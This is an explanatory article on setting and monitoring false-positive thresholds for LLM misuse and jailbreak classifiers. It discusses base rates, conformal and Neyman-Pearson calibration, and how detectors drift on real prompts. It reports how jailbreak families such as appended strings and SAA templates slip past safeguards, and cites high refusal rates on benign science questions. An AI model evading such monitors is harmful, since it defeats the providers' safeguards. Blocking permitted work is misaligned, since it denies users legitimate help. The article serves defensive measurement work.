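# Keeping the false-positive rate of misuse classifiers stable as user prompts change

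## What a false-positive rate measures and why it moves

Companies that offer large language models to the public screen their use with a second model, called a misuse classifier, which is usually smaller and cheaper to run than the one that answers. The classifier scores each prompt, or each prompt together with its answer, for signs that the user wants help the company prohibits. It looks for open requests, such as asking how to make a nerve agent, and for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model give help that its developers trained it to refuse.

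The classifier gives each prompt a score, and the system flags the prompt if its score is above a threshold that the company chooses. Some systems then refuse to answer. Claude Fable 5, a model that Anthropic released for general use in June 2026, instead passes a flagged request to a less capable model. Cisco, which builds detection tools for AI systems, describes policies that block a request at one score, raise an alert at a lower score, and only annotate a log at an even lower one.

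The scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlap (a student and a poisoner can type the same sentence), so no threshold separates them cleanly. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also interrupts more people who are doing nothing wrong. One common way to choose a threshold is to first decide the highest tolerable false-positive rate. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) capped the false-positive rate of Anthropic's classifiers, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks under that cap.

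### Five rates and one identity

A prompt is benign if the provider's written policy allows it, whatever its topic, and misuse if the policy does not. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign prompts that the classifier flags. The detection rate is the share of misuse prompts that it flags. Machine-learning papers also call this recall or the true-positive rate. Both rates are conditional probabilities. For example, in the older field of network intrusion detection, *A Survey on Security Metrics* (2016) gives the FPR as the probability of an alarm given that there is no intrusion. The FPR is calculated only from benign prompts and the detection rate only from misuse prompts, so neither depends on the ratio of benign to misuse prompts.

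The remaining rates do depend on the balance between them. The base rate is the share of all prompts that are misuse. The flag rate is the share of all prompts that the classifier flags, rightly or wrongly. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A simple identity ties them together:

flag rate = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × FPR

The first term counts correct flags and the second counts false ones, so precision is the first term divided by the whole sum.

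Suppose a classifier with an FPR of 0.1% and a detection rate of 90% screens a million prompts. If the base rate of misuse is 0.01%, it flags 90 of the 100 misuse prompts and about 1,000 of the 999,900 benign ones, so about 8% of its flags are correct. If the base rate rises to 0.1%, it flags 900 of the 1,000 misuse prompts and 999 of the 999,000 benign ones, so about 47% of its flags are correct. The FPR is 0.1% in both cases, so a benign prompt is just as likely to be flagged. Someone reading only the flags would mistakenly think the classifier had become much better.

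Cisco says attacks are "usually below 0.1% of traffic". This is a vendor's rule of thumb, not a published count, but if it is roughly right, the second case is near the top of the usual range, and most flags are mistakes at an FPR of 0.1%. If attacks made up 0.01% of traffic and the classifier still detected 90% of them, a provider would need an FPR of about 0.009%, or one false flag per 11,000 benign prompts, for half the flags to be correct.

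In 2000, Stefan Axelsson described the base-rate fallacy in intrusion detection, where people hear that false alarms are rare among harmless events and conclude that they are rare among alarms. Two decades later, Erbacher (2022) complained in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that there was still no clear understanding of what a low false-alarm rate means.

*Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026), written at Cisco, argues that providers should control the FPR rather than precision. Precision shifts whenever the number of attackers changes, and attackers are few, hard to label and always changing. The FPR depends only on the scores of benign prompts, and providers have plenty of those. This argument seems right if the aim is to measure the nuisance to people who type harmless prompts. It is less obviously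 right where a flag leads to something more serious than an interrupted answer, such as a suspended account. The provider then needs to know how likely it is that the flagged user did something wrong, which precision measures.

Published figures for live traffic are often flag rates, whatever they are called. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system refused 0.05% of queries in live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 through December 2025, and calls this the flag rate. Because misuse is rare, the identity gives an FPR close to that figure. Even if every flag was a mistake, the FPR was barely above 0.05%. If the base rate was 0.01% and the system caught 90% of misuse, then 90 in every 500 flags were correct and the FPR was about 0.041%.

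Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 random conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, and they count the whole increase as false positives. But 0.38% of 5,000 is only 19 conversations, so a handful of real misuse cases among them would change the figure noticeably. The rate also depends on the unit counted. Anthropic said at Fable 5's launch that its safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average, but a session can contain many prompts, so that figure is not directly comparable with a rate per query.

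### Four changes that look alike

A provider whose flag rate climbs from 0.11% to 0.19% cannot tell from that number what has happened. Misuse may have become ten times as common, as in the example above, in which case the classifier is working as intended. Or the base rate may have stayed at 0.01% while the FPR rose from 0.1% to 0.18%, in which case the classifier is interrupting nearly twice as many innocent people. It helps to distinguish four kinds of change and ask which numbers in the identity each one affects when everything else stays the same.

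| What changes | Base rate | Detection rate | FPR | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How common misuse is | moves | stays | stays | moves |
| The mix of benign prompts | stays | stays | moves | moves |
| The methods of attack | stays | moves | stays | moves slightly |
| The classifier or the guarded model | stays | can move | can move | can move |

Precision can move in every row, which is another reason why it makes a poor dial for finding out what went wrong.

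When misuse becomes more or less common, the threshold still works as its designers intended, but estimating the new base rate from the flags requires a detection rate that the provider seldom knows.

New attack methods can sharply lower the detection rate without changing the FPR. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of a detector that uses the internal signals of the guarded model, Llama-3. The detector caught 96.9% of 850 harmful requests, but only 0.7% when a published jailbreak appended a string of text to them. The benign prompts and the threshold were the same in both tests. Such a large drop would barely change the flag rate: at a base rate of 0.01% and an FPR of 0.1%, a fall in detection from 90% to zero lowers the flag rate from 0.109% to 0.100%. A provider that monitors only its flags could lose nearly all its protection and mistake the change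 for normal weekly variation.

Retraining the classifier can change the FPR and the detection rate at the same time, because the new version scores the same prompts differently. In Cisco's example, a customer chooses a setting that flags one benign request in 1,000, but after a silent update it might flag one in 200 or one in 20,000. Changing the guarded model can also shift both rates, even if the classifier stays the same. The system that Cunningham and colleagues describe includes a probe, a very small classifier that takes the guarded model's internal activations as input, and scores the answer as well as the prompt. A new guarded model has different activations and writes different answers, so the scores change.

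These changes can also trigger one another. Attacks evolve quickly, as Berlin points out, so security teams constantly retrain and redeploy their classifiers. An attack that has no direct effect on the FPR can therefore change it a few weeks later, when the team deploys a new classifier trained to stop the attack.

### When the topics shift

The mix of benign prompts is the least conspicuous of the four, because nobody has to do anything wrong and nothing has to break. A classifier's overall FPR is an average of its rates on different groups of benign prompts, weighted by how large each group is. Take a classifier that flags 0.05% of general prompts and 2.5% of biology prompts, and suppose that biology makes up 2% of benign traffic. The overall FPR is

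0.98 × 0.05% + 0.02 × 2.5% ≈ 0.10%

Then a university term begins, or a laboratory signs up, and biology grows to 10% of benign traffic:

0.90 × 0.05% + 0.10 × 2.5% ≈ 0.30%

The false-positive rate has tripled, although the threshold and the classifier's treatment of any given prompt haven't changed. If the provider set the threshold for a target rate of 0.1%, the realised rate, meaning the rate on live traffic, is now three times the target. Per million benign prompts, false flags rise from about 990 to about 2,950, and the share that comes from biology prompts rises from half to 85%. Even when the average rate was on target, it did not reflect how often biologists were wrongly flagged.

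The group rates here are invented, but real classifiers show gaps of this kind. The classifiers that added 0.38 percentage points of refusals on general Claude.ai traffic blocked 3.4% of queries in a sample of 1,000 chemistry conversations, on top of those that the guarded model refused by itself. Sharma and colleagues also ran them on chemistry questions from two standard tests of language models. The FPR was 1.50% on the chemistry part of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 26.05% on the chemistry part of GPQA, whose technical questions are much harder. Those classifiers date from January 2025 and Anthropic has since replaced them, but the results show that the false-positive rate can vary widely within a single subject. If the chemists among a provider's users become more expert, the chemistry rate will rise even if chemistry's share of traffic does not.

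Fable 5's flag rates show the same effect on a larger scale, because Anthropic launched the model with safeguards meant to divert most requests about biology and chemistry. The model falls back in under 5% of sessions on average, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on deeplearning.ai, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw it fall back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions.

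The mix can shift even if the users and what they type stay the same. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory and web search results. A product team that turns on web search therefore changes the text that the classifier scores.

Benign traffic may shift often enough to affect the false-positive rate. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on tidy, curated instructions frequently missed their target rates on real users' prompts. Berlin calls benign traffic "comparatively stable" next to attackers' traffic, which is plausible, but he tested his method on credit-card transactions, which don't take up new topics as conversations do. According to Cisco's own summary, the method's accuracy also depends on benign traffic staying fairly constant.

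### Who decides what is benign

All these rates depend on how the provider's policy divides prompts into benign and misuse. Sharma and colleagues write their policy as a "constitution", a list of natural-language rules that class explaining high-school chemistry as harmless and purifying restricted chemicals as harmful. A policy can also restrict topics where most users are innocent. According to Anthropic's help page, Fable 5 should divert a large fraction of what the company considers dual-use biology, including virology and drug design. If a vaccine researcher's virology question triggers the classifier, the flag is correct under that policy, so the FPR can be low even when the classifier frustrates many scientists.

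A provider can therefore change its measured FPR by editing its usage policy. In the earlier example of a million prompts with a base rate of 0.1%, the classifier flags 900 of 1,000 misuse prompts and 999 benign ones. Suppose 500 of the misuse prompts ask for help finding software vulnerabilities, and the classifier flags 450 of these. If the provider decides to allow such requests but doesn't retrain the classifier, those 450 flags become false positives. The FPR rises from 0.1% to about 0.145%, the base rate halves, and precision drops from 47% to 24%. The flag rate stays the same because the prompts and flags have not changed.

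After a policy change, the provider normally retrains the classifier to match, which makes the effect of the policy hard to isolate. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in testing after the company rewrote the constitution and retrained the classifier on it. Some of that drop must come from a classifier that distinguishes prompts better and some from rules that permit more, but the single figure does not separate the two effects.

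Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which announced the successor model in September 2026, reports 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives than before, in part because users may now use the model to find vulnerabilities. This figure may count the old classifier's flags on vulnerability hunting as mistakes, although they were correct under the policy at the time. Or the classifier may wrongly flag fewer similar requests because its target is narrower. How much the classifier itself has improved depends on which explanation is right.

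A provider may also deliberately block prompts that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls the safety margin. In its August post, Anthropic counts low-risk requests inside the margin as false positives. In the system card for Fable 5.1, the technical report that accompanies the model, it defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block", which, taken literally, excludes anything the company blocks on purpose. The same classifier on the same traffic would therefore have a higher FPR under the first definition. Comparing FPRs across a policy change requires labelling prompts from both periods by the same rules, which in practice means relabelling the old prompts under the new rules.

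## Setting a threshold from a sample of benign prompts

To flag 0.1% of benign prompts, a provider can run the classifier on a calibration sample of benign prompts and sort the scores from highest to lowest. In a sample of 50,000 prompts, 0.1% is 50 prompts, so the provider sets the threshold at the 51st-highest score, which leaves 50 prompts above it. For n prompts and a target rate p, the threshold is the score that n × p of the prompts exceed, called a quantile of the benign scores. The sample must not include prompts from the classifier's training data, because training lowers the scores of those benign prompts and a threshold based on them would be too low for new ones.

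Cunningham and colleagues set several of Anthropic's thresholds in roughly this way, choosing the value that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's GPT models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a different method for Google DeepMind's probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose each threshold by minimising a weighted sum of the false-positive rate and the share of attacks missed, with the most weight on false positives. This method doesn't hold the false-positive rate at a chosen value. If attacks become harder to tell from ordinary requests, the threshold that minimises the sum may give a different false-positive rate even though the benign prompts are the same, whereas a threshold set at a quantile of the benign scores would not change.

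### How many prompts an estimate needs

A calibration sample is a random draw, and another draw would give a different threshold. At a fixed threshold with a true rate p, the number of flags among n benign prompts follows a binomial distribution with mean np and, when p is small, a standard deviation of about √(np). Roughly 95% of samples fall within two standard deviations of the mean, so the relative error is r ≈ 2/√(np). Solving for n gives the planning rule that Berlin recommends:

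n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

| Target rate | Prompts for ±50% | Prompts for ±25% | Prompts for ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,600 | 6,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.1% | 16,000 | 64,000 | 400,000 |
| 0.01% | 160,000 | 640,000 | 4,000,000 |

Whatever the target false-positive rate, keeping the realised rate within ±50% of it takes about 16 benign prompts above the threshold in the sample. Keeping it within ±25% takes about 64, and within ±10% about 400. A provider that calibrates for 0.1% on 16,000 prompts has about 16 above the threshold, so it should expect a realised rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.15%, even if its traffic never changes.

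By the same arithmetic, the 0.38-point rise in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.55 points.

### From an estimate to a guarantee

When the threshold is set at a plain quantile of the sample's scores, the true false-positive rate is above the target about as often as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016) showed this in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* with 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 points each. In each data set, they picked the lowest threshold that kept the sample false-positive rate at or below 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several splits of the data, did no better.

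A provider that has promised a customer a false-positive rate of at most 0.1% needs a stricter rule. Neyman–Pearson classification sets an upper limit, α, on the false-positive rate and minimizes missed misuse within that limit. Tong and colleagues add a tolerance, δ, which is the highest probability the provider will accept that the sample produces a threshold whose true false-positive rate exceeds α.

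Their rule uses only the order of the scores. Sort the n benign scores from lowest to highest and consider the k-th as a threshold. Somewhere on the scale lies the ideal threshold, the score that exactly a share α of all benign prompts exceed. The k-th score is too low only if it falls below that ideal, which means that at least k of the n calibration scores fell below it. Each score does so independently with probability 1 − α, so the chance of breaking the ceiling is

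v(k) = Σ C(n, j) (1 − α)^j α^(n−j), summed over j from k to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The provider takes the smallest k for which v(k) is at most δ. The formula contains nothing about the classifier or the shape of its scores. A bad classifier will catch little misuse at the resulting threshold, but the ceiling holds just as well.

The safest threshold is the highest score in the sample, and its false-positive rate exceeds the ceiling α with probability (1 − α)^n. The rule requires this probability to be at most δ, so n must be at least ln δ / ln(1 − α). In Tong and colleagues' example, with a 5% ceiling and 95% confidence, 59 benign examples are enough. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses 10% as the default for both the ceiling and the tolerance, which requires 22. Misuse classifiers use much lower ceilings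 and so need larger samples. At 95% confidence, a 0.1% ceiling requires 2,995 benign prompts and a 0.01% ceiling requires 29,956.

These are minimum sizes, and a provider that stops there pays in detection. The formula gives the following for a 0.1% ceiling at 95% confidence:

| Benign prompts in the sample | Prompts above a plain quantile | Prompts above the guaranteed threshold | Average realised rate with the guarantee |
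|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 2 | 0 | 0.033% |
| 16,000 | 16 | 9 | 0.062% |
| 64,000 | 64 | 50 | 0.080% |

With 2,995 prompts, the provider uses only a third of its false-positive budget on average and lets through any misuse that scores between the two thresholds. With 64,000 prompts, it uses four fifths of the budget.

A threshold can meet a false-positive target on a small sample even when its true rate is above the target. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a study of text-similarity filters for AI agents, sets a threshold from 192 legitimate replies so that at most three of them raise an alert, which keeps the rate in the sample below 2%. But a threshold set at the fourth-highest of 192 independent scores has about a 46% chance of producing a true false-positive rate above 2%. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than 2%, the threshold would have to be the highest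 score in the sample.

### Conformal p-values and exchangeability

Conformal prediction, a family of methods that attach statistical guarantees to the output of any model, starts from the same sorted list. It gives each new prompt a p-value that records how unusual its score would be for a benign prompt:

p-value = (1 + number of calibration scores at or above the new score) / (n + 1)

Suppose the sample holds 15,999 prompts and 7 of them score at least as high as the new one. The p-value is 8/16,000, or 0.05%, so a provider with a target false-positive rate of 0.1% flags the prompt. The method works because a new benign prompt is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 16,000, which gives it a 0.1% chance of landing in the top 16. The p-value is not the probability that the prompt is benign, which would depend on the base rate of misuse.

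The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), so a 0.1% target needs only 999 benign prompts, a third of what the Neyman–Pearson rule requires. The conformal guarantee is weaker, though. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that it holds on average over many possible calibration samples, while a company usually has one. For a single sample, the paper shows that the true false-positive rate follows a beta distribution, whose relative spread is about 1/√(np), in line with the planning rule. With 999 prompts and a 0.1% target, the rate averages 0.1% but has a 37% chance of being above 0.1% and a 14% chance of being above 0.2%. The Neyman–Pearson rule can be read as raising the threshold until this distribution gives a small enough chance of exceeding the ceiling.

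A further correction covers companies that use several thresholds or choose one after looking at the results. Bates and colleagues raise the p-values so that, with a chosen confidence, every threshold keeps to its intended false-positive rate at once. With 1,000 calibration examples and 90% confidence, one version of the correction raises the smallest possible p-value from about 0.1% to about 0.46%. A company with only 1,000 prompts therefore could not use this version to certify a threshold for a 0.1% false-positive rate.

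Conformal p-values assume that the calibration prompts and the new benign prompt are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. If the prompts were shuffled together, someone who knew the classifier could do no better than chance at picking out the new one. Prompts drawn independently from one unchanging source are always exchangeable. The Neyman–Pearson rule and the single-sample guarantees of Bates and colleagues need the stronger condition of independent draws.

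Prompts from last spring and prompts from this week are not exchangeable if the topics have changed. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case bound: if the old and new benign distributions differ by ε in total variation (the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any event), the realised false-positive rate is at most α + ε, where α is the target. This is reassuring at the targets usual in statistics but nearly useless at 0.1%, because a change that affects 1% of benign traffic raises the bound to 1.1%, eleven times the target.

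A shortage of data can also cause some of the excess false positives that are blamed on a shift in prompts. In one of their settings, Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 1% target on 200 prompts from Dolly, a public set of instructions. The Neyman–Pearson rule would require 299 prompts to keep the true false-positive rate below 1% with 95% confidence. If the threshold is set at the third-highest of 200 scores, there is about a 24% chance that the true rate is above 2%, even on prompts of exactly the same kind.

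### One scale across model releases

A threshold applies to only one version of a classifier, because retraining changes the scores. Berlin's method gives customers a second, calibrated score that means the same thing in every version. Fixed points, which he calls anchors, match this score to false-positive rates: 0.30 corresponds to 1%, 0.50 to 0.1%, 0.70 to 0.01% and 0.85 to 0.001%. With each release, the developers use benign examples to refit the conversion from raw to calibrated scores, so customers don't need to change their settings.

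The conversion uses two fitted curves, the first of which maps false-positive rates to raw scores. To fit it, Berlin sorts the n benign scores and assigns a rate to each. The k-th highest score has an average false-positive rate of k/(n + 1) on fresh prompts, slightly less than k/n, because n scores divide the scale into n + 1 gaps that are equally likely to contain the next one. Berlin uses a similar formula for the median rate, (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365). At a rate of 0.1% with 50,000 prompts, this differs from k/n by only about 0.6% in relative terms, while the sampling error is about ±28%. Because the assigned rates are medians and the method doesn't add the safety margin of the Neyman–Pearson rule, the false-positive rate of a threshold read off the curve will exceed its target about half the time.

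The second curve ships with the classifier. To build it, Berlin takes about 10,000 rates, closely spaced at the low end, and looks up the raw score for each on the first curve and the calibrated score from the anchors. He then fits a rising curve through these pairs to convert any raw score directly to a calibrated one. The file stays below 200 kilobytes even when the calibration sample has ten million examples. The curve is a straight-line extrapolation below the lowest rate measurable from the sample, and Berlin advises collecting more data instead of relying on the extrapolation.

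He tested the method on a public set of credit-card transactions, fitting it on 59,706 legitimate ones and checking it on another 139,315:

| Calibrated score | Target rate | Rate on held-out transactions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 10.053% |
| 0.30 | 1% | 1.023% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.0093% |

The last row is based on only 13 transactions, and its 95% interval is 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the close match is partly luck. The match in the row above is also partly luck, because with 59,706 transactions the expected error at 0.1% is about ±26%.

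It is unclear how well this result applies to prompts. Cisco, which sells the kind of detector the method serves, ran the test on card-fraud data. It split a single data set at random, which makes the two halves exchangeable by construction. The test also used only one classifier, so it did not compare one release with the next, which is the method's purpose. The logic should still apply to prompts, because any classifier can be calibrated on benign scores. But each release has its own sampling error. If two releases were calibrated on separate samples of 64,000 prompts, their false-positive rates at the 0.1% setting could differ by about 35% from sampling error alone.

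### What spoils a sample

The formulas so far assume that every prompt in the sample is benign, that the prompts are independent, and that no two have the same score. Real samples violate all three assumptions, even when traffic is steady.

A provider that calibrates on unlabelled traffic fixes its flag rate rather than its false-positive rate, because the sample may contain unnoticed misuse. If 0.1% of the sample is misuse and the classifier catches 70% of it at the chosen threshold, a flag rate of 0.1% leaves only 0.03% for benign prompts. The high-scoring misuse has pushed the threshold up. At a base rate of 0.01% and 90% detection, the false-positive rate would be about 0.09%, and the provider could ignore the problem. Misuse that the classifier misses has even less effect, since it only adds unflagged prompts to the sample. If such prompts make up 1% of the sample, an intended false-positive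 rate of 0.1% becomes roughly 0.101%.

Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, measured the effect with detectors of unusual images. With a target false-positive rate of 1%, the actual rate was 0.8%, 0.5% and 0.4% when unnoticed outliers made up 1%, 3% and 5% of the calibration sample. At 5% contamination, the detectors caught about half as many outliers as they would have with a clean sample.

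Deleting the highest-scoring examples, which are the most likely outliers, also deletes false positives that the sample is supposed to measure. When Bashari and colleagues deleted as many top scores as there were outliers, the realised rates rose to 1.7%, 2.7% and 3.6%. When they instead labelled the 50 highest-scoring examples by hand and removed only the confirmed outliers, the rates were 1.0%, 1.0% and 0.8%. Labelling 50 randomly chosen examples and calibrating on those alone was useless at a 1% target, because 50 scores can't produce a p-value that low. Their proof for labelling the top scores covers up to α(n + 1) labels. For a sample of 64,000 prompts and a 0.1% target, that is 64 labels, which a reviewer could get through in a day.

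Near-duplicates also increase the error in the estimated false-positive rate, but less noticeably. People paste the same long instructions into chatbots, and programs send them by the thousand. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) reports a single template in as many as 81,196 WildChat conversations. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later and larger release of WildChat, counts 774 openings of 500 characters that each begin at least 100 conversations. Together, those conversations make up 39% of the data. Near-copies tend to get similar scores, so if 60 of the 64 prompts above a threshold share a template, the sample holds roughly five independent observations of the tail, and the error is closer to ±90% than to ±25%.

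Deleting the copies is not obviously right either. *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) describes a clean-up that shrank WildChat from about 990,000 conversations to 520,000. A threshold set on the remainder would be correct for traffic without repeats, which no provider has. If the templates will keep coming, their copies belong in the estimate, because the classifier may wrongly flag each one. The error bars need to change instead. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* sensibly computes its intervals for false alerts on test replies by resampling 24 whole groups of replies, each built from the same template, instead of single replies. But several of the largest WildChat templates arrived in short bursts, and for those a provider has to guess whether the burst will return.

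A threshold can't separate prompts with the same score, so when many prompts tie at the top of the scale, the false-positive rate jumps from one value to another with nothing in between. Berlin chose a simple linear classifier for his test because the output of a boosted-tree model, a common alternative, flattened out at a rate of around 0.1%, where many providers want to set their thresholds. Even so, he reports that 24 legitimate transactions in the calibration sample shared the highest score. This would make every rate between zero and 0.04% unreachable, which is hard to reconcile with the 0.01% rate he reports on the same sample.

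Scores that a language model states in words or digits are much coarser. Bista and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4 for the probability that an email was phishing, and it used only 11 different numbers across nearly 40,000 emails. A threshold chosen on validation data for a 1% false-positive rate gave 4.0% on test emails. The validation set had 1,705 legitimate emails, far too many for sampling error to explain the gap. The quantile probably fell inside a block of tied scores, and the rule flagged the whole block. The conformal rule counts validation emails that tie with the new email as scoring at least as high, so its threshold moved up to the next score. There the false-positive rate was 0.8%, and detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. At a target of 0.1%, the same scorer caught only 4% of malicious emails.

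More distinct scores improve detection. When Bista and colleagues averaged three randomised answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of using one answer, the number of distinct scores rose from 33 to 105, and detection under the conformal rule rose from 28.5% to 73.2% at a false-positive rate of about 0.5%. Averaging also triples the cost of every check. They also tried breaking ties at random. This recovered much of the detection lost with GPT-4o's ordinary scores, but 17% of the decisions then depended on the random draw, so the same email could pass one day and be flagged the next.

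## How far fixed thresholds drift on real prompts

A large, clean calibration sample gives the right threshold only for prompts like the ones in it. Researchers who build detectors often calibrate on instructions that people wrote to train chatbots, because these are free, tidy and almost certainly harmless. Real users paste in half a document, forget to ask a question and make typos. Several studies from 2026 set a threshold on one collection of prompts, then applied it without changing it to another collection and counted the false positives.

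### From curated prompts to real users

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, reported that their detector, MTK, caught 95% of jailbreaks against Llama-2 while flagging 5% of benign prompts from Dolly. Tehabsim and colleagues took the released code and set its threshold for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 Dolly prompts. They roughly reproduced the published result, catching 92.9% of one family of attacks and flagging about 5% of fresh Dolly prompts. On ToxicChat, a collection of prompts from real chatbot users, the same threshold flagged 23.6%.

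MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts, half benign and half malicious. At every layer of the guarded model, it counts how many malicious references are closer to the prompt than the nearest benign ones. It flags the prompt if the sequence of counts across layers looks unusual for a benign prompt. Tehabsim and colleagues ran the same test on four other detectors, three of which read the guarded model's internal signals. GradSafe compares the gradients a prompt produces (the changes it would make to the model's parameters in training) with those of known safe and unsafe prompts. HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the hidden layers. The third is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations of MTK's reference prompts. The fourth detector, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable each stretch of the text is.

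Each detector guarded four chat models in turn. With the threshold set for 5% on Dolly, the false-positive rates on 500 ToxicChat prompts were:

| Detector | Llama-2 7B | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
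| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

On 500 prompts from WildChat, 19 of the 20 pairs of detector and model exceeded the target false-positive rate, although one had only 26 flags where the target allowed 25. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, at 1.6%. It stayed below the target because it flagged almost nothing, and it caught only 3.7% of attacks.

A sample of 200 prompts is small, so some of the excess could be due to chance. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, chance could plausibly raise the measured rate to about 9%. Sixteen of the 20 rates in the table are above that limit, and most cases stay above it after a correction for multiple comparisons. For MTK only, the researchers also calibrated on ToxicChat samples as small as the Dolly one. If sample size were the problem, these thresholds should have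 missed the target by about as much as the Dolly threshold did, but their false-positive rates were lower.

The thresholds were too low because Dolly prompts get lower scores than real users' prompts. For MTK and the linear probe, this is partly because 300 of the 800 benign reference prompts also come from Dolly. The researchers kept those 300 out of the calibration sample, but other Dolly prompts resemble them, so the effect is similar to calibrating on training data, but milder. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and its false-positive rates still rose to between 12% and 17%.

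Some of the extra flags could also be correct, because software assigned the benign labels in WildChat and may have missed some misuse. Removing prompts with explicit jailbreak markers made little difference. This rules out the crudest jailbreaks as the cause, but not plain requests for harmful help, which have no such markers.

Thresholds carried over better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though not exactly. Both collections contain prompts that people sent to chatbots for their own purposes, and neither supplied any of MTK's reference prompts, so their benign scores are probably more alike. The study did not test this explanation.

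### What a corrected threshold costs

Calibrating on ToxicChat instead of Dolly brought the false-positive rates back to about 5% (between 3.2% and 5.4% for MTK), but it meant higher thresholds for nearly every detector, and these let more attacks through. Tehabsim and colleagues measured detection on twelve families of published jailbreaks, which include translating a request into Zulu, splitting it into harmless-looking parts, and using persuasion. The averages for Llama-2 were:

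| Detector | Dolly threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 5% target | ToxicChat threshold, 1% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 96.5% | 57.0% | 12.5% |
| Linear probe | 95.4% | 70.5% | 36.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.5% | 69.7% | 22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 62.0% | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| Windowed perplexity | 34.3% | 25.2% | 17.1% |

The detection rates in the first column came with false-positive rates above the 5% target. MTK's 96.5% detection rate, for example, came with false flags on almost a quarter of ToxicChat prompts. At the 1% target, the highest average detection rate of any model-internal detector across the four models was 41.6%, from the linear probe on Llama-3.

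Papers on jailbreak detection usually report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a random attack scores higher than a random benign prompt. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it is a poor guide to detection when only the top 1% of benign scores may be flagged. On Llama-3, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.962 but caught only 17.4% of attacks at a 1% false-positive target. Even at a 5% target, 11 of the 16 pairings of a model-internal detector with a model missed more than 80% of the attacks in at least one sizeable family, despite an AUROC of at least 0.85 on that family.

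Detection can also change abruptly with the threshold. SAA attacks, which wrap a request in a template and append a string of characters, have very similar scores. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of them at a realised false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. A provider that lowered its false-positive rate from 7.6% to a 5% target would lose nearly all its protection against SAA.

The choice of reference prompts had equally large effects. When Tehabsim and colleagues redrew MTK's reference bank at random and recalibrated each time, detection of SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100% at the same 5% target. They then replaced 200 of the malicious references with prompts built like SAA attacks. On Llama-3, this raised detection of SAA from 0.2% to 100% and lowered average detection of the other eleven attack families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, detection of SAA fell from 43.8% to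 32.4%, and average detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. Because recalibration kept the false-positive target the same, a provider that monitored only its false-positive rate would not have noticed any of these changes.

The four guarded models date from 2023 and 2024 and have 7 to 8 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current commercial models. The detection rates are probably optimistic, because the test used published attacks that no one had tuned against the detectors. The results at the 1% target are also imprecise, because 1% of the 500 test prompts is only five. The detectors actually flagged between two and ten.

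### Leaving out whole datasets

Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated on one source and tested on another, but the training data for the linear probe and MTK included other prompts from Dolly. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested linear probes on sources absent from their training data. It used 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The usual procedure shuffles all the datasets together, trains on part of the mixture and tests on the rest. Fomin instead trained on all the datasets except one, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for each dataset.

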